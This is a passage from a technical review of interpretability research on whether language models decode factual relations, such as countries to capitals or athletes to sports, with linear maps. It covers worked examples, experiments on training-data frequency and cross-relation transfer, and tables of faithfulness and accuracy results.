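is a solution, as multiplying by U confirms.

For example, let the unembeddings be (1, 0) for "trumpet" and (1, 1) for "guitar", and let their separate directions be (2, 0) and (0, 3), with no offsets. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (−2, 3) combines the two directions. It sends the subject vector (1, 1) to (2, 1), which scores 2 for "trumpet" and 3 for "guitar", the same scores the separate directions give. Suppose we add "tuba" with the unembedding (0, 1), which is the unembedding of "guitar" minus that of "trumpet". Under the single map, the score for "tuba" is always the score for "guitar" minus the score for "trumpet", which is 1 here, while a separate direction for "tuba" could give it any score.

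The equivalence concerns comparisons among the listed objects, whereas faithfulness compares all tokens in the vocabulary. The equivalence also requires that the objects have different first tokens and that there be no more objects than the hidden state has dimensions. No relation in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues comes near that limit.

When a relation has few objects, a good fit cannot show that a model uses one map rather than a separate direction for each object. Separate directions also require fewer numbers. In GPT-J, the directions and offsets for five sports take 20,485 numbers, while a full map takes nearly 17 million. The probes of Valer and colleagues have separate weights for each of 2 to 20 possible answers, and one could normally rewrite each probe as a relation map without changing its predictions.

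### Objects that were not used to fit the map

The two descriptions differ when the object is new. A map fitted on France and Italy provides a direction for Oslo, Wᵀu_Oslo, without using any fact about Norway, while separate directions for Paris and Rome provide none. In relations where almost every subject has its own object, testing the map on new subjects also tests it on new objects.

Capitals and superlatives pass this test fairly well. Hernandez and colleagues measured high faithfulness for both in GPT-J on new subjects, whose objects were almost all absent from the eight examples.

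A cleaner test uses the 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. Rohweder and colleagues decoded each country's capital with a map estimated from the other 21 countries, and got 12 right. A collection of separately fitted directions could not have produced any of these 12 answers, because the fitting used neither the country nor its capital.

The linear maps for fathers and CEOs fail the same test. The test is much easier for sports, because the dataset contains only five sports and eight examples can cover most of them. The sports map's 95% faithfulness is therefore good evidence for linear decoding, but weak evidence that the map would work for new objects.

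### Turning a map into directions

Chanin and colleagues tested whether a shared map helps to find the directions of individual objects. They define a concept as a relation together with an object, such as "located in France". First they estimate a relation map from about 20 examples, balanced across objects. Then they invert it at each training example of the object, average the results and scale the average to length one:

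v_o = mean of W⁺(o − b)

Here o is a hidden state for the object and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, limited to its 192 strongest directions. They assign a new city to the country whose v_o has the largest dot product with the city's vector.

This direction generally differs from Wᵀu_o. Suppose W stretches one axis by 10 and leaves another unchanged. For the target (1, 1), the transpose gives (10, 1) and the inverse gives (0.1, 1), which are about 79° apart. The transpose gives the direction for measuring an object's score, while the inverse gives the change in the subject vector that would produce the object.

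If the map is exact, then o − b = Ws, so applying the inverse gives W⁺Ws, the part of the subject vector that lies in the 192 directions. The method then amounts to averaging the vectors of all French cities in the training data after discarding the parts that don't affect the map's output. Chanin and colleagues compared it with averaging the full vectors and with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. They trained on half of each relation's facts and tested on the other half. They also edited the subject vector by subtracting the old object's direction and adding the new one.

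| Method | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-7B, successful edits | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Inverted map, final layer and first token only | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average of subject vectors | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The shared map clearly helps with edits, but its benefit for classification is less certain. In Llama-2-7B, most of the gain in accuracy over the support vector machine came from taking the object's hidden state at an earlier layer and averaging over all its tokens. In GPT-J, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only two of five random splits of the data, and the support vector machine was better in one of them. These tests give every fact equal weight, while the table averages over relations.

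A further experiment shows more directly that objects share a map. Chanin and colleagues estimated W from a single example and used it to find the direction for one object. The example had either that object or a different object of the same relation. For "located in France", for instance, it could be a city in France or a city in another country. Surprisingly, examples with a different object worked better, giving an accuracy of 69%, compared with 31% for examples with the same object. Edits succeeded in 70% and 31% of cases, respectively. A derivative taken at a city in one country is evidently useful for finding the direction for another country.

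Chanin and colleagues do not know why the same object works so badly, but the algebra suggests a reason. With one example (s₁, o₁), the constant is b = o₁ − Ws₁, so

W⁺(o − b) = W⁺(o − o₁) + W⁺Ws₁

If o and o₁ represent the same country, the first term is nearly zero. The rest is part of one city's vector and contains no comparison between France and any other country.

The method still needs an example of every object to compute its direction, so it cannot classify a city as Norwegian without a Norwegian example. For the same reason, the study leaves out capitals and other one-to-one relations, which best distinguish a map from separate directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to hierarchies, using linear maps such as one from the hidden state of "Tokyo" to that of "Japan". Because the target is a hidden state, this version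 can handle names of several tokens.

### Do more objects make a map less faithful?

Object cardinality is the mean number of subjects that share an object. It ranges from 1.0 to 189 across the 28 relations that Rohweder and colleagues tested on OLMo-3-7B. Cardinality alone correlates only weakly with faithfulness (rank correlation 0.36), but it helps explain the errors in predicting faithfulness from the entity lens, their readout of what a subject evokes. When they fitted a straight line to predict each relation's faithfulness from its lens score, the deviations from the line rose with cardinality (rank correlation 0.60).

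The relations furthest above the line are the genders of first names (by 29 percentage points), people's universities (26) and the continents of landmarks (24). Those furthest below are fathers (38), mothers (30) and CEOs (26). Rohweder and colleagues explain that it is easy to select the right answer with a map when there are only a handful of possible answers, such as two genders. When there are hundreds, faithfulness is close to zero regardless of the lens results.

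Guessing may account for much of the upper end. The dataset has 19 first names and two genders. If OLMo gives only two answers, the more common one covers at least 10 names, or 53%, which is also the map's faithfulness. A constant answer would also do well for universities, many of which share a first token, and for continents, since most of the landmarks are in Antarctica. These three relations do not show that having few objects makes a relation more linear.

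Cardinality also doesn't distinguish capitals from fathers, since it is 1.0 for both. A more useful quantity is the number of distinct objects, which is the number of facts divided by the cardinality.

| Relation | Distinct objects (approximate) | Subjects per object | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 63.6 | 95% |
| Country's currency | 23 | 1.3 | 40% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 1.0 | 88% |
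| Person's native language | 30 | 30.6 | 92% |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 11.7 | 47% |
| Superhero's archnemesis | 87 | 1.1 | 30% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 9.2 | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | 164 | 4.1 | 54% |
| Person's father | 970 | 1.0 | 7% |

Across all 28 relations, the number of distinct objects has a rank correlation of about −0.7 with faithfulness. This is nearly as strong as the correlation for the entity lens, and it fits the guess of Hernandez and colleagues. However, the relations with the most objects are also the ones whose objects are people's names, so the data cannot separate the effect of having many objects from the effect of those objects being names. The count also depends on the dataset, which lists only 24 of the world's nearly 200 capitals. And relations with similar counts, such as capitals and currencies, can have very different scores.

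"Father of" may also be a poor example of a single relation. Chanin and colleagues report that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. So some of its correct answers could be guesses from the surname, while others are facts it has learned about a particular person. One map would have to reproduce both kinds of answer, and no published test appears to separate them.

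### Is there room for a thousand objects?

With only two dimensions, many objects would certainly cause trouble. Place n objects evenly around a circle of radius 1, and suppose the map's output lands exactly on the right one. The dot product with the right object is 1, and with either neighbour it is cos(360/n degrees). The right object therefore wins by a margin of

1 − cos(360/n degrees)

This is 0.19 for 10 objects and 0.002 for 100. With 10 objects, the output can be up to 18 degrees off before a neighbour scores higher, but with 100, only 1.8 degrees. Making the circle larger would not help if the map's errors grew in proportion, because the angles would stay the same.

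More dimensions relieve the crowding because objects can be at right angles to each other. In 100 dimensions, each of 100 objects can have its own axis, so the dot product between any two is 0 and the margin is 1 instead of 0.002. The right angles don't have to be exact. If we choose 1,000 directions at random in 4,096 dimensions, every pair will almost certainly have a dot product below 0.1, which leaves a margin of at least 0.9. In 200 dimensions, roughly the number that Chanin and colleagues found useful for inverting maps, the margin would still almost certainly be above 0.5 for every pair.

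Geometry therefore does not prevent one linear map from handling a thousand fathers. But real unembeddings are not random, and those of first names may be close together, which would reduce the margins. The map W also cannot send two people to different fathers if their subject vectors differ only in directions that W maps to zero. The map for sports needs only enough information to tell five groups of athletes apart, while the map for fathers needs enough to give almost every person a different answer. The low scores suggest that models usually do not keep that much information about fathers in a linear form.

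### When a subject has several objects

India has several official languages, and a film can have several genres. A map gives each input only one output, so it cannot send India to both the vector for Hindi and the vector for English. Using a separate map for each group of subjects does not help, because India would still get only one output from its group's map.

One output vector can give high scores to several tokens. Suppose the unembeddings of "Hindi" and "English" have length 1 and are at right angles. If a map sends India to their sum, both languages score 1. The same map can send Britain to the unembedding of "English", which scores 1 for "English" and 0 for "Hindi". A single map then gives the right languages for both countries, provided we accept every object above some score instead of only the highest-scoring one.

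Adding correct answers together also requires enough dimensions, because in a crowded space the sum can favour a wrong one. If ten objects are evenly spaced on a circle and the two correct ones are at 0 and 72 degrees, their sum points to 36 degrees, where a wrong object sits. That object scores 1.62, while the correct ones score only 1.31 each.

The test by Nedumpozhimana and colleagues does not allow this solution, because its equation Ls + Ro = 0 forces R to map Hindi and English to the same point. The error for part-whole pairs, where most words have several partners, was between 1.11 and 1.30 in the three models. It was about 0.33 for opposites such as "up" and "down", where fewer words have several partners. The researchers also found higher errors for pairs such as "banana" and "green", since a banana can also be yellow. These results do not rule out a single map that scores the objects.

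Choosing the cutoff for such a map is also difficult. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (2023) compared several rules for selecting a set from a model's ranked answers, such as keeping a fixed number of answers or all those above a certain probability. The average probability cutoff was 0.22 for the official languages of countries, but 0.02 for the elements in a chemical compound. A cutoff that suits one relation would therefore miss most of the correct answers for another, or include many wrong ones.

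Faithfulness needs no cutoff, but it counts the map as wrong if it answers "English" where the model answers "Hindi".

Language models seem to find several answers at once. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how models list objects, such as the cities of a country. At each step, attention carries information about the subject forward, and the layers that follow raise the scores of all the answers, including those the model has already given. The model then suppresses the earlier answers, partly by attending to them in the text.

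A relation map could at best reproduce the first part of this process. The subject vector for France comes before the list of cities, so it does not record which cities the model has already named. Predicting the next city would require those names as a further input, however many maps one fitted to the subject vectors. Yan and Jia did not test whether the first part is linear, so a single map from the country might still raise all its cities together.

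## Does the map depend on how often facts appear in training data?

In both the capital and father relations, almost every subject has a different object, but one linear map works for most capitals and almost no fathers. Countries and their capitals, such as France and Paris, also appear together in text far more often than actors and their fathers do. A model may form a linear map for a relation only after training on enough text that connects the relation's subjects to their objects.

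### Counting facts in the training data

Merullo and colleagues tested this idea on 25 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, minus the one between landmarks and continents. They needed models with public training data, so they chose GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, with one billion and seven billion parameters. For every fact, they counted how often the subject and object occur together, using the whole corpus for GPT-J and the training batches for OLMo. Counting by batch gave them the number of co-occurrences up to each of eight checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

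They then estimated the relation maps and measured causality, the share of edits that change the model's output to a chosen object. Causality has a 0.82 correlation with the relation's mean co-occurrence count, and weaker correlations with the frequency of the subjects alone and of the objects alone.

Causality passes 0.9 once the mean count of a relation's facts in the training data is above roughly 1,000 for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. For the OLMo models, each model's threshold is the same whenever in training a relation reaches it. A relation with very common facts can therefore have a good map at an early checkpoint, while one with rare facts may still lack one at the end. This suggests that frequency matters beyond the general improvement that comes with more training.

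Reaching a model's threshold is closer to sufficient than necessary for a good map, since some relations below the threshold have good maps too. The thresholds also suggest that larger models need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this, and GPT-J's count comes from a different corpus.

Few-shot accuracy, the share of facts a model completes correctly after seeing a few examples in the prompt, is also highly correlated with causality. The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. Few-shot accuracy was 84%, but causality was only 44%, and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. The model can evidently complete these facts without having a single map that captures them.

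A model may work out some of those answers from the name rather than recall them as stored facts. In "rho01 Cnc", for example, "Cnc" is the astronomers' abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. It is also uncertain whether the map fails on this relation, because ridge regression gets better results on it.

### Estimating frequency from a map

If frequent facts lead to good maps, it should be possible to estimate how frequent the facts were from the quality of a map. Merullo and colleagues tried this by training a regression model to predict how often a term appears in a language model's training data, using measures of map quality and the language model's own accuracy and probabilities. They trained the regression on one language model and applied it to another with a different corpus, counting a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the actual count. This method could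 be useful for models such as GPT-6.2 or Claude, whose developers do not publish their training data.

The method predicted the counts of objects fairly well. Predictions that used the maps were clearly better than those based only on the language model's accuracy and probabilities. For subject-object pairs, the maps hardly improved on always guessing the average count.

This is odd, because the count of pairs correlates best with causality. The generous scoring may partly explain it. If most pairs have counts of a similar size, a constant guess will often be within a factor of ten of the true count, which leaves little for the maps to add. But the result also means a map's quality is a poor guide to how often a model has seen a particular fact.

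### Weaker correlations in OLMo 3

Rohweder and colleagues compared frequency with faithfulness for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B and found much weaker correlations. They counted the training documents that mention a fact's subject, its object or both, and averaged these counts over the facts of each relation.

| Frequency measure | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Documents with the subject | 0.14 |
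| Documents with the object | 0.57 |
| Documents with both | 0.46 |
| Share of the subject's documents that mention the object | 0.45 |
| Share of the object's documents that mention the subject | −0.41 |

With only 28 relations, a measured correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the table cannot show that object frequency matters more than co-occurrence. All of these correlations are weaker than the entity lens's correlation on the same model.

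Object frequency may partly reflect how many distinct objects a relation has. Relations with few distinct objects tend to have common words as objects, such as "football" or "English", while those with hundreds tend to have the names of particular people. Relations with fewer distinct objects also tend to have more faithful maps, so object frequency might predict faithfulness without affecting it.

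The negative correlation in the last row has a similar explanation. Suppose that 100 documents mention an actor, 10 mention the actor's father and 8 mention both. The father appears in 8% of the actor's documents, but the actor appears in 80% of the father's. By contrast, most documents about a footballer mention football, but only a tiny share of the documents about football mention the player. The values in the last row are therefore high for relations with obscure objects, which usually have poor maps.

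Several differences could explain the gap between 0.82 and 0.46. The most obvious is that the two figures use different scores, causality and faithfulness. A map can work well for edits without being very faithful, and GPT-J's map for currencies is an example. If countries and their currencies often appear together, this relation strengthens the link between frequency and causality but weakens the link between frequency and faithfulness.

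The relations also differ in kind. Three of the 28 relations tested on OLMo 3 are about first names, such as the religion that a name suggests. These are associations rather than facts, and a document can mention a common first name and a religion for many unrelated reasons. Two of the three have maps that are 97% faithful.

The counting method is another possible reason. For OLMo 3, a document counts once, however often it mentions the pair and however far apart the two names are. A long document that mentions France at the start and Paris at the end counts as much as a sentence that states the capital. Merullo and colleagues counted within OLMo's training batches, which is closer to what the model could learn from.

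Both studies searched for names as strings of text, which is unreliable. "Buffalo", for instance, can mean a city, a football team or an animal. To measure the problem, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, marked every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team". When they retrieved many passages per entity, 84% of those found by an exact search for the full name were about the entity. This fell to 27% when the search also included alternative names and ignored capital letters, while it stayed above 97% with their own annotations. Such errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, but they affect both studies, so they explain the gap only if they distort the OLMo 3 counts more.

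Counting how often a fact appears in one language can also understate how much a model has learned about it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that OLMo-7B usually recalls frequent facts better, whatever the language. But it also recalls some facts that are rare in a non-English language, mostly because it learned them from English text.

Finally, the models differ. If causality levels off above a few thousand co-occurrences, a newer model with more training data could have most relations above that level, and frequency would no longer distinguish them. No published study appears to have applied both scores and both ways of counting to the same model, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown.

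### Rare relations and rare facts

Merullo and colleagues provide evidence that relations made up mostly of rare facts lack a good linear map. Whether a good map fails on the rare facts within its relation is a separate question, which their correlation cannot answer.

The frequency measure is an average across each relation's facts, so very different distributions can produce the same value. If a relation has 24 countries with a mean count of 1,000, every country might appear with its capital 1,000 times, or one country might do so 24,000 times and the rest never. Suppose the map works for 20 of the 24. The relation would contribute the same point to the correlation whether the four failures were the countries with the lowest counts or a random selection.

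The difference affects how many maps a relation needs. If the map for capitals doesn't work for rare facts, the model might have one map for well-known countries and another for obscure ones, or store each obscure capital separately. A split by frequency could be informative because we can tell that a country is obscure without knowing its capital.

The most direct evidence on rare facts comes from the test by Rohweder and colleagues on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals was right for 7 of the 9 original countries but only 5 of the 13 added ones, which appear less often in text. The map for largest cities had the same scores.

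The numbers are small. If the map worked equally well for both groups, a split at least this favourable to the original countries would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The result for largest cities is hardly independent confirmation, because it uses the same countries and model.

The selection of countries could also affect the comparison. A country was included only if the model could name both its capital and its largest city. All nine original countries met this requirement, but only 13 of the 22 candidates for the added group did. For most of the rejected countries, such as Ecuador and the Philippines, the model gave the capital when asked for the largest city. The added countries are therefore the candidates the model knew best, and the map still did poorly on them.

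When the map got a capital wrong, it sometimes repeated the country's name, produced a meaningless fragment, or chose a famous city connected with the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland. Rarity is a poor explanation for the Geneva error, since Switzerland is a well-known country. Its capital, Bern, may be less prominent than Geneva in the model's vector for Switzerland. If so, prominence would matter more than the number of mentions.

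One map could have the right matrix for all 22 countries and still make these errors if the vectors of the rarer countries contain a weaker signal for the capital. In that case, the rarer countries would not need a second map, and increasing the scale β for them might correct some of the answers. A direct test would be to fit a map on some rare countries, try it on other rare ones, and compare it with a map fitted on the same number of common ones. Thirteen countries are too few for this, but a relation with hundreds of subjects, such as company headquarters, would have enough.

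Studies of recall also suggest that models can encode a rare fact but have trouble recalling it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Models had encoded the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but they were less likely to recall an encoded fact directly if it was rare. The study tested answers rather than hidden states, so it doesn't show whether a relation map would also miss these facts.

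Frequency does not fully determine which facts a model learns, either. Gottesman and colleagues trained models with up to one billion parameters on their annotated Wikipedia text. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, or how often people view the pages about them. Yet during training, the largest model learned some facts that had appeared in only one to ten passages and forgot some that had appeared in more than a thousand. Facts in that most frequent group were more likely to be recalled correctly if the text named both entities instead of using words such as "he" or "the team".

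### Does frequency cause a linear map?

All the evidence on maps so far is correlational. Frequent facts are usually also ones that the model answers correctly, that are easy to recover from its subject vectors, and that many authors have expressed in different words. Any of these, rather than frequency itself, could produce a good map.

How accurately a model recalls facts can be separated to some extent from how linearly it represents them. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) built new relations by replacing the objects of known ones with arbitrary words. For example, "Europe" might become "crab" and "Asia" "zebra". They trained a model to answer "crab" for Paris without explaining the rule, then tested whether it would also answer "crab" for Munich. Before training, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original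 object from the subject's hidden state, and how often the model recalled that object.

Across 70 relations and 11 models, the probe's accuracy predicted success on the new relation much better than recall did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 for the probe and 0.63 to 0.74 for recall. Controlling for how often the subjects appear in a large training corpus hardly changed the probe's correlations, which stayed between 0.85 and 0.91. Linear structure therefore doesn't simply reflect accurate recall or well-known subjects. But Mehri and Schütze controlled for the frequency of subjects, not of subject-object pairs. They also included only relations in which several subjects share each object, so their result doesn't cover relations such as a country's capital or a person's father.

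Researchers have to change the training data to find out what frequency causes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Rewriting History* (2025), using early checkpoints of OLMo 2. They identified facts that the model learned during one stretch of training, replaced the documents in that stretch that mention both subject and object, and repeated the training. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common object. That advantage disappeared when they replaced every document that mentions either the subject or the object. Moving documents that mention both to an earlier stretch of training helped the model learn the facts sooner.

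Co-occurrence helps a model learn facts, but it is not the only cause. Co-occurrences from earlier in training may also contribute, as may documents that mention only one of the two entities. Replacing those documents also changes far more of the training text in that stretch, 17% to 44%, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for documents with both names. Nadkarni and colleagues measured only whether the model chose the right answer, so they could not tell whether a relation map became better or worse.

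Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured something close to linear structure. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with facts such as birthplace and employer. In one version, each person had a single biography in fixed wording. The models memorised the text, but after training on questions about half of the people, they could hardly answer questions about the other half. Longer training on the biographies did not help. When each person had several biographies that varied in wording or sentence order, the models could answer questions about the other half. Nearly linear probes could then extract the facts from the hidden states at the person's name. Without the variation, much of the information was available only at later words in the biography.

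Repetition alone is therefore not enough to put a fact in the subject vector, where a relation map could extract it. The counts behind the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found may partly measure variety of wording, because a fact that appears thousands of times on the internet is probably phrased in many different ways.

In the same experiments, giving varied biographies to only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, also improved accuracy for people who had just one biography. Varied text about common subjects can therefore make facts about rare subjects easier to extract. The model could be applying a map it learned from common facts to rare ones, which would then not need their own maps. However, accuracy on questions does not test whether the two groups share a map.

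No published experiment appears to have varied only the frequency of facts in training data and then measured relation maps. Such an experiment should be feasible with small models. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters, some on text in which a few countries are very common and most are rare, and others on text in which all are about equally common. The models had to choose the larger of two countries. Those trained on the natural, uneven distribution went through an early phase of choosing whichever country they had seen more often. This phase was much weaker in models trained on the even distribution, which also learned the correct comparison sooner.

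The same approach could test both claims about frequency. One could invent several relations with the same number of objects and equally varied wording, but make some relations' facts more frequent. If only the frequent relations developed good maps, frequency would be the cause. To test rare facts, one could make some subjects within one relation ten times as common as the rest, fit a map on the common ones, and check whether it gives the correct objects for the rare ones.

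## Do different relations share a map?

The relations "landmark is in country" and "dish comes from country" have different subjects but the same kind of object, so a single affine map could send the Eiffel Tower to France and sushi to Japan. If language models work this way, "one map per relation" is too fine-grained, and one map might cover everything that belongs to a country.

### Using one relation's map on another's subjects

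*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* tests this idea by applying the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of every other relation. This gives 2,162 scores, in addition to 47 for maps applied to their own relation. Christ and colleagues train their maps instead of calculating them from derivatives. They compare the output with the true object rather than the model's answer, so the scores they call faithfulness measure accuracy.

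On Hernandez and colleagues' original dataset, most maps worked best on their own relation. Few worked on others, though several of these transfers scored above 70%. Because the relations in that dataset have little in common, Christ and colleagues also built a set of 79 relations that deliberately overlap. On GPT-J, the maps for these relations formed blocks. Maps within a block worked on each other's subjects, but maps from unrelated blocks scored zero on each other's. One block covers relations whose objects are countries, and another covers opposites of nouns, adjectives and other parts of speech. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B have similar blocks.

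GPT-J associates genders with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics, and the maps for these three relations are interchangeable. Each map is right about 65% of the time on any of the three. The map for occupations is even more accurate on characteristics than the map trained on them.

But with only two possible answers, "man" and "woman", a map that gives the same answer for every subject could score 50% or more. If the same answer is more common in all three relations, such maps would also be interchangeable. The country block is better evidence, because a single answer cannot be right for many different countries.

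Some maps transfer for reasons unrelated to meaning. The map for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because "greatest" often starts with the same token as "great", and only the first token counts. A whole block of maps is interchangeable because they copy the subject without decoding any facts about it. For example, the name of a species begins with its genus, as in *Homo sapiens*, and a film often has the same title as the book it adapts. A map that copies the start of the subject works for both relations, and also for computer chips named after their makers and theorems named after mathematicians.

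### Do the maps extract properties?

Christ and colleagues conclude that relation maps extract coarse properties, such as country or gender, rather than specific relations. On this view, the same map in GPT-J gives the country associated with a dish, a landmark or a city.

The gender relations formed two blocks instead of the expected one. In one block, the subjects are occupations, degrees and characteristics. In the other, they are the names of actors, authors, athletes, scientists and fictional characters. Both blocks have the same two possible answers, so relations can have the same property as their object without having interchangeable maps. The kind of subject matters too, perhaps because the model encodes gender in different directions for names and job titles.

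Even so, one map might cover both blocks. A map trained only on names isn't fitted to the directions in which job titles encode gender, so it would fail on job titles even if a map trained on both could handle both. Failed transfer therefore shows that the two maps differ, but not that the relations need different maps. Testing whether they do would require training one map on both blocks and trying it on new subjects from each.

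The other complication is a group of relations about age, in which Christ and colleagues included the young of animals, the typical age of people in an occupation, and the age at which famous people died. None of these relations' maps worked on another relation. This is less surprising, because the answers are words like "lamb", words like "young", and numbers, respectively. Relations evidently need to share possible answers, not just a topic, for their maps to be interchangeable.

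Shared answers can also make different relations look alike. The dataset lists both the capital and the largest city for 18 countries, and in nine of them the two are the same city. A perfect map for capitals would therefore give the correct largest city for those nine countries.

### Building 47 matrices from a few

Relations can share parts of their maps even if the maps are not interchangeable. In GPT-J, each relation matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. If we stack the matrices like the pages of a book, we get a three-way array, or tensor, whose dimensions correspond to the subject, the object and the relation. Christ and colleagues replace this array with three shared matrices and a small core. One version calculates an object in four steps:

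1. A shared matrix reduces the subject vector from 4,096 numbers to 100.
2. Another shared matrix reduces a vector for the relation from 4,096 numbers to 8.
3. The core, which has 100 × 8 × 100 numbers, combines the two results into 100 numbers.
4. A third shared matrix expands these to 4,096 numbers, which GPT-J's decoder turns into a token.

The three matrices contain 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) = 851,968 numbers and the core contains 80,000, for a total of 931,968. The method adds a 1 to the end of the subject vector, and the weights for this extra entry act as the constant b. Training adjusts only these numbers and leaves the language model unchanged.

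The 8 numbers for a relation act as weights on 8 shared matrices:

W = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₈B₈

This is close to Paccanaro and Hinton's suggestion of building relation matrices from a smaller set. *TuckER* (Balažević, Allen and Hospedales, 2019) used the same kind of factorisation to predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, and called the shared matrices "prototype" relation matrices. It also proved that the factorisation can represent any set of facts if it has as many prototypes as relations and as many dimensions as entities. Compression is therefore informative only if there are far fewer prototypes than relations, as with 8 prototypes for 47 relations.

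Compressed maps with fewer than a million numbers were more accurate than 47 separate maps calculated from derivatives, which averaged 41%. The compressed maps had an advantage, because they were trained on all the facts, while the derivative method used only eight per relation. But they also did better than separate low-rank matrices trained in the same way, which is a fairer comparison.

However, a matrix of rank k takes 8,192k numbers, so a budget of one million limits each of the 47 separate matrices to rank 2. The shared version described above can give every relation a matrix of rank up to 100, because all the relations use the same 100 input directions and 100 output directions. Its advantage shows that relations can share these directions, which is a weaker claim than that they share a map. Sharing directions also explains how the original 47 relations could be so compressible even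 though their maps rarely worked on each other's subjects.

The compressed maps performed much worse on facts left out of training. Across the 79 relations, their average accuracy was 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common object. They beat that guess on 49 relations, matched it on 8 and did worse on the other 22.

### Predicting the map for a new relation

If relations are mixtures of a few prototypes, the right mixture for a new relation might be predictable from its vector. Christ and colleagues tested this by leaving entire relations out of training. The trained network then produced a map for each of 20 unseen relations from that relation's vector. The maps beat always guessing the most common answer on 15 of the relations, and beat the derivative method on 12.

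But the network succeeded only on new relations very close to ones in the training set. A network trained to map cities to their countries, for instance, could reuse that map for urban areas. Christ and colleagues found that the network generalised only when the map for the new relation was effectively interchangeable with one it had already learned. Adding a nonlinear network to process the relation's vector did not help much.

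Arithmetic gave a very different result. Christ and colleagues trained the network on some of 50 relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy on the untrained relations was 96%, close to the 99% on the trained ones. Reusing a learned map cannot explain this, because "plus 6" and "plus 7" give different answers for every number.

The unseen relations still had close neighbours, since 40 of the 50 relations add or subtract 20 or less. The network could usually interpolate, for example finding "plus 7" from "plus 6" and "plus 8". If GPT-J represents numbers roughly along a line, all these maps could even share the same matrix W and differ only in the constant b, which would move the output by the right number of steps. Christ and colleagues do not report whether the maps have this form. Relations such as "father of" and "capital of" have no obvious order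 in which to interpolate.

As a control, Christ and colleagues replaced the arithmetic relations' vectors with random ones. The network could still memorise the training facts perfectly, but its accuracy on new facts fell drastically, so its generalisation depended on information in the original vectors.

### Swapping the subject terms

A relation map adds an anchor, b, to a subject term, βWs. Rohweder and colleagues tested whether two relations can use the same subject term by swapping it between them. To find Brazil's capital, for example, they combined the anchor for capitals with the subject term for largest cities:

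βW_largest s + b_capital

This test needs relations with the same subjects but different answers, so Rohweder and colleagues used their 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city. They also swapped subject terms between the sports and positions of 24 athletes. No test subject appeared among the examples in the prompts. The table shows how many objects were correct.

| Anchor | Subjects | With its own subject term | With the other relation's subject term | Anchor alone |
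|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The anchor for capitals still gave 12 correct capitals when paired with the subject term for largest cities, and 11 of them were the same as before. The anchor alone gave none, so the subject term must have supplied the information about the country. But the subject term alone cannot have determined which of the country's cities was produced, because it gives largest cities when paired with its own anchor.

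The results for athletes are less clear because the anchors alone give the correct answer at least a quarter of the time. Still, most of the correct answers with swapped terms must depend on the athlete.

The exact counts depend partly on chance. When Rohweder and colleagues repeated the swap with 500 random anchors for each relation, the other relation's subject term did slightly worse on average for all four relations: 9.7 versus 10.7 correct capitals, 9.3 versus 11.3 largest cities, 17.3 versus 18.3 positions, and 20.4 versus 22.0 sports. They had also chosen the scale β = 3 after looking at an earlier version of the experiment with the same athletes and seven of the same countries. This may have raised the scores, though it would not obviously favour one subject term over another.

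### One matrix with several constants?

The swap shows that the property view cannot be right about the whole map. A single map for "a city of this country" would give the same city for both relations, so at least one answer would be wrong for each of the 22 countries.

The two studies are compatible if relations share the matrix W but each has its own constant b. Suppose the subject term for Brazil adds 5 points to São Paulo, 4 to Brasília, and nothing to cities in other countries. The constant for capitals adds 3 points to every capital, and the constant for largest cities adds 3 to every country's largest city.

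| City | Subject term for Brazil | With the capital anchor | With the largest-city anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Brasília | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Canberra | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The same matrix then gives the right answer to both questions. The anchor for capitals cannot distinguish Brasília from Canberra by itself, which fits its score of zero in the experiment. In this picture, the matrix extracts a property, much as Christ and colleagues propose, and the constant determines the kind of answer. Their test could not have detected this because they always transferred W and b together, so two relations with the same matrix and different constants would have looked unrelated.

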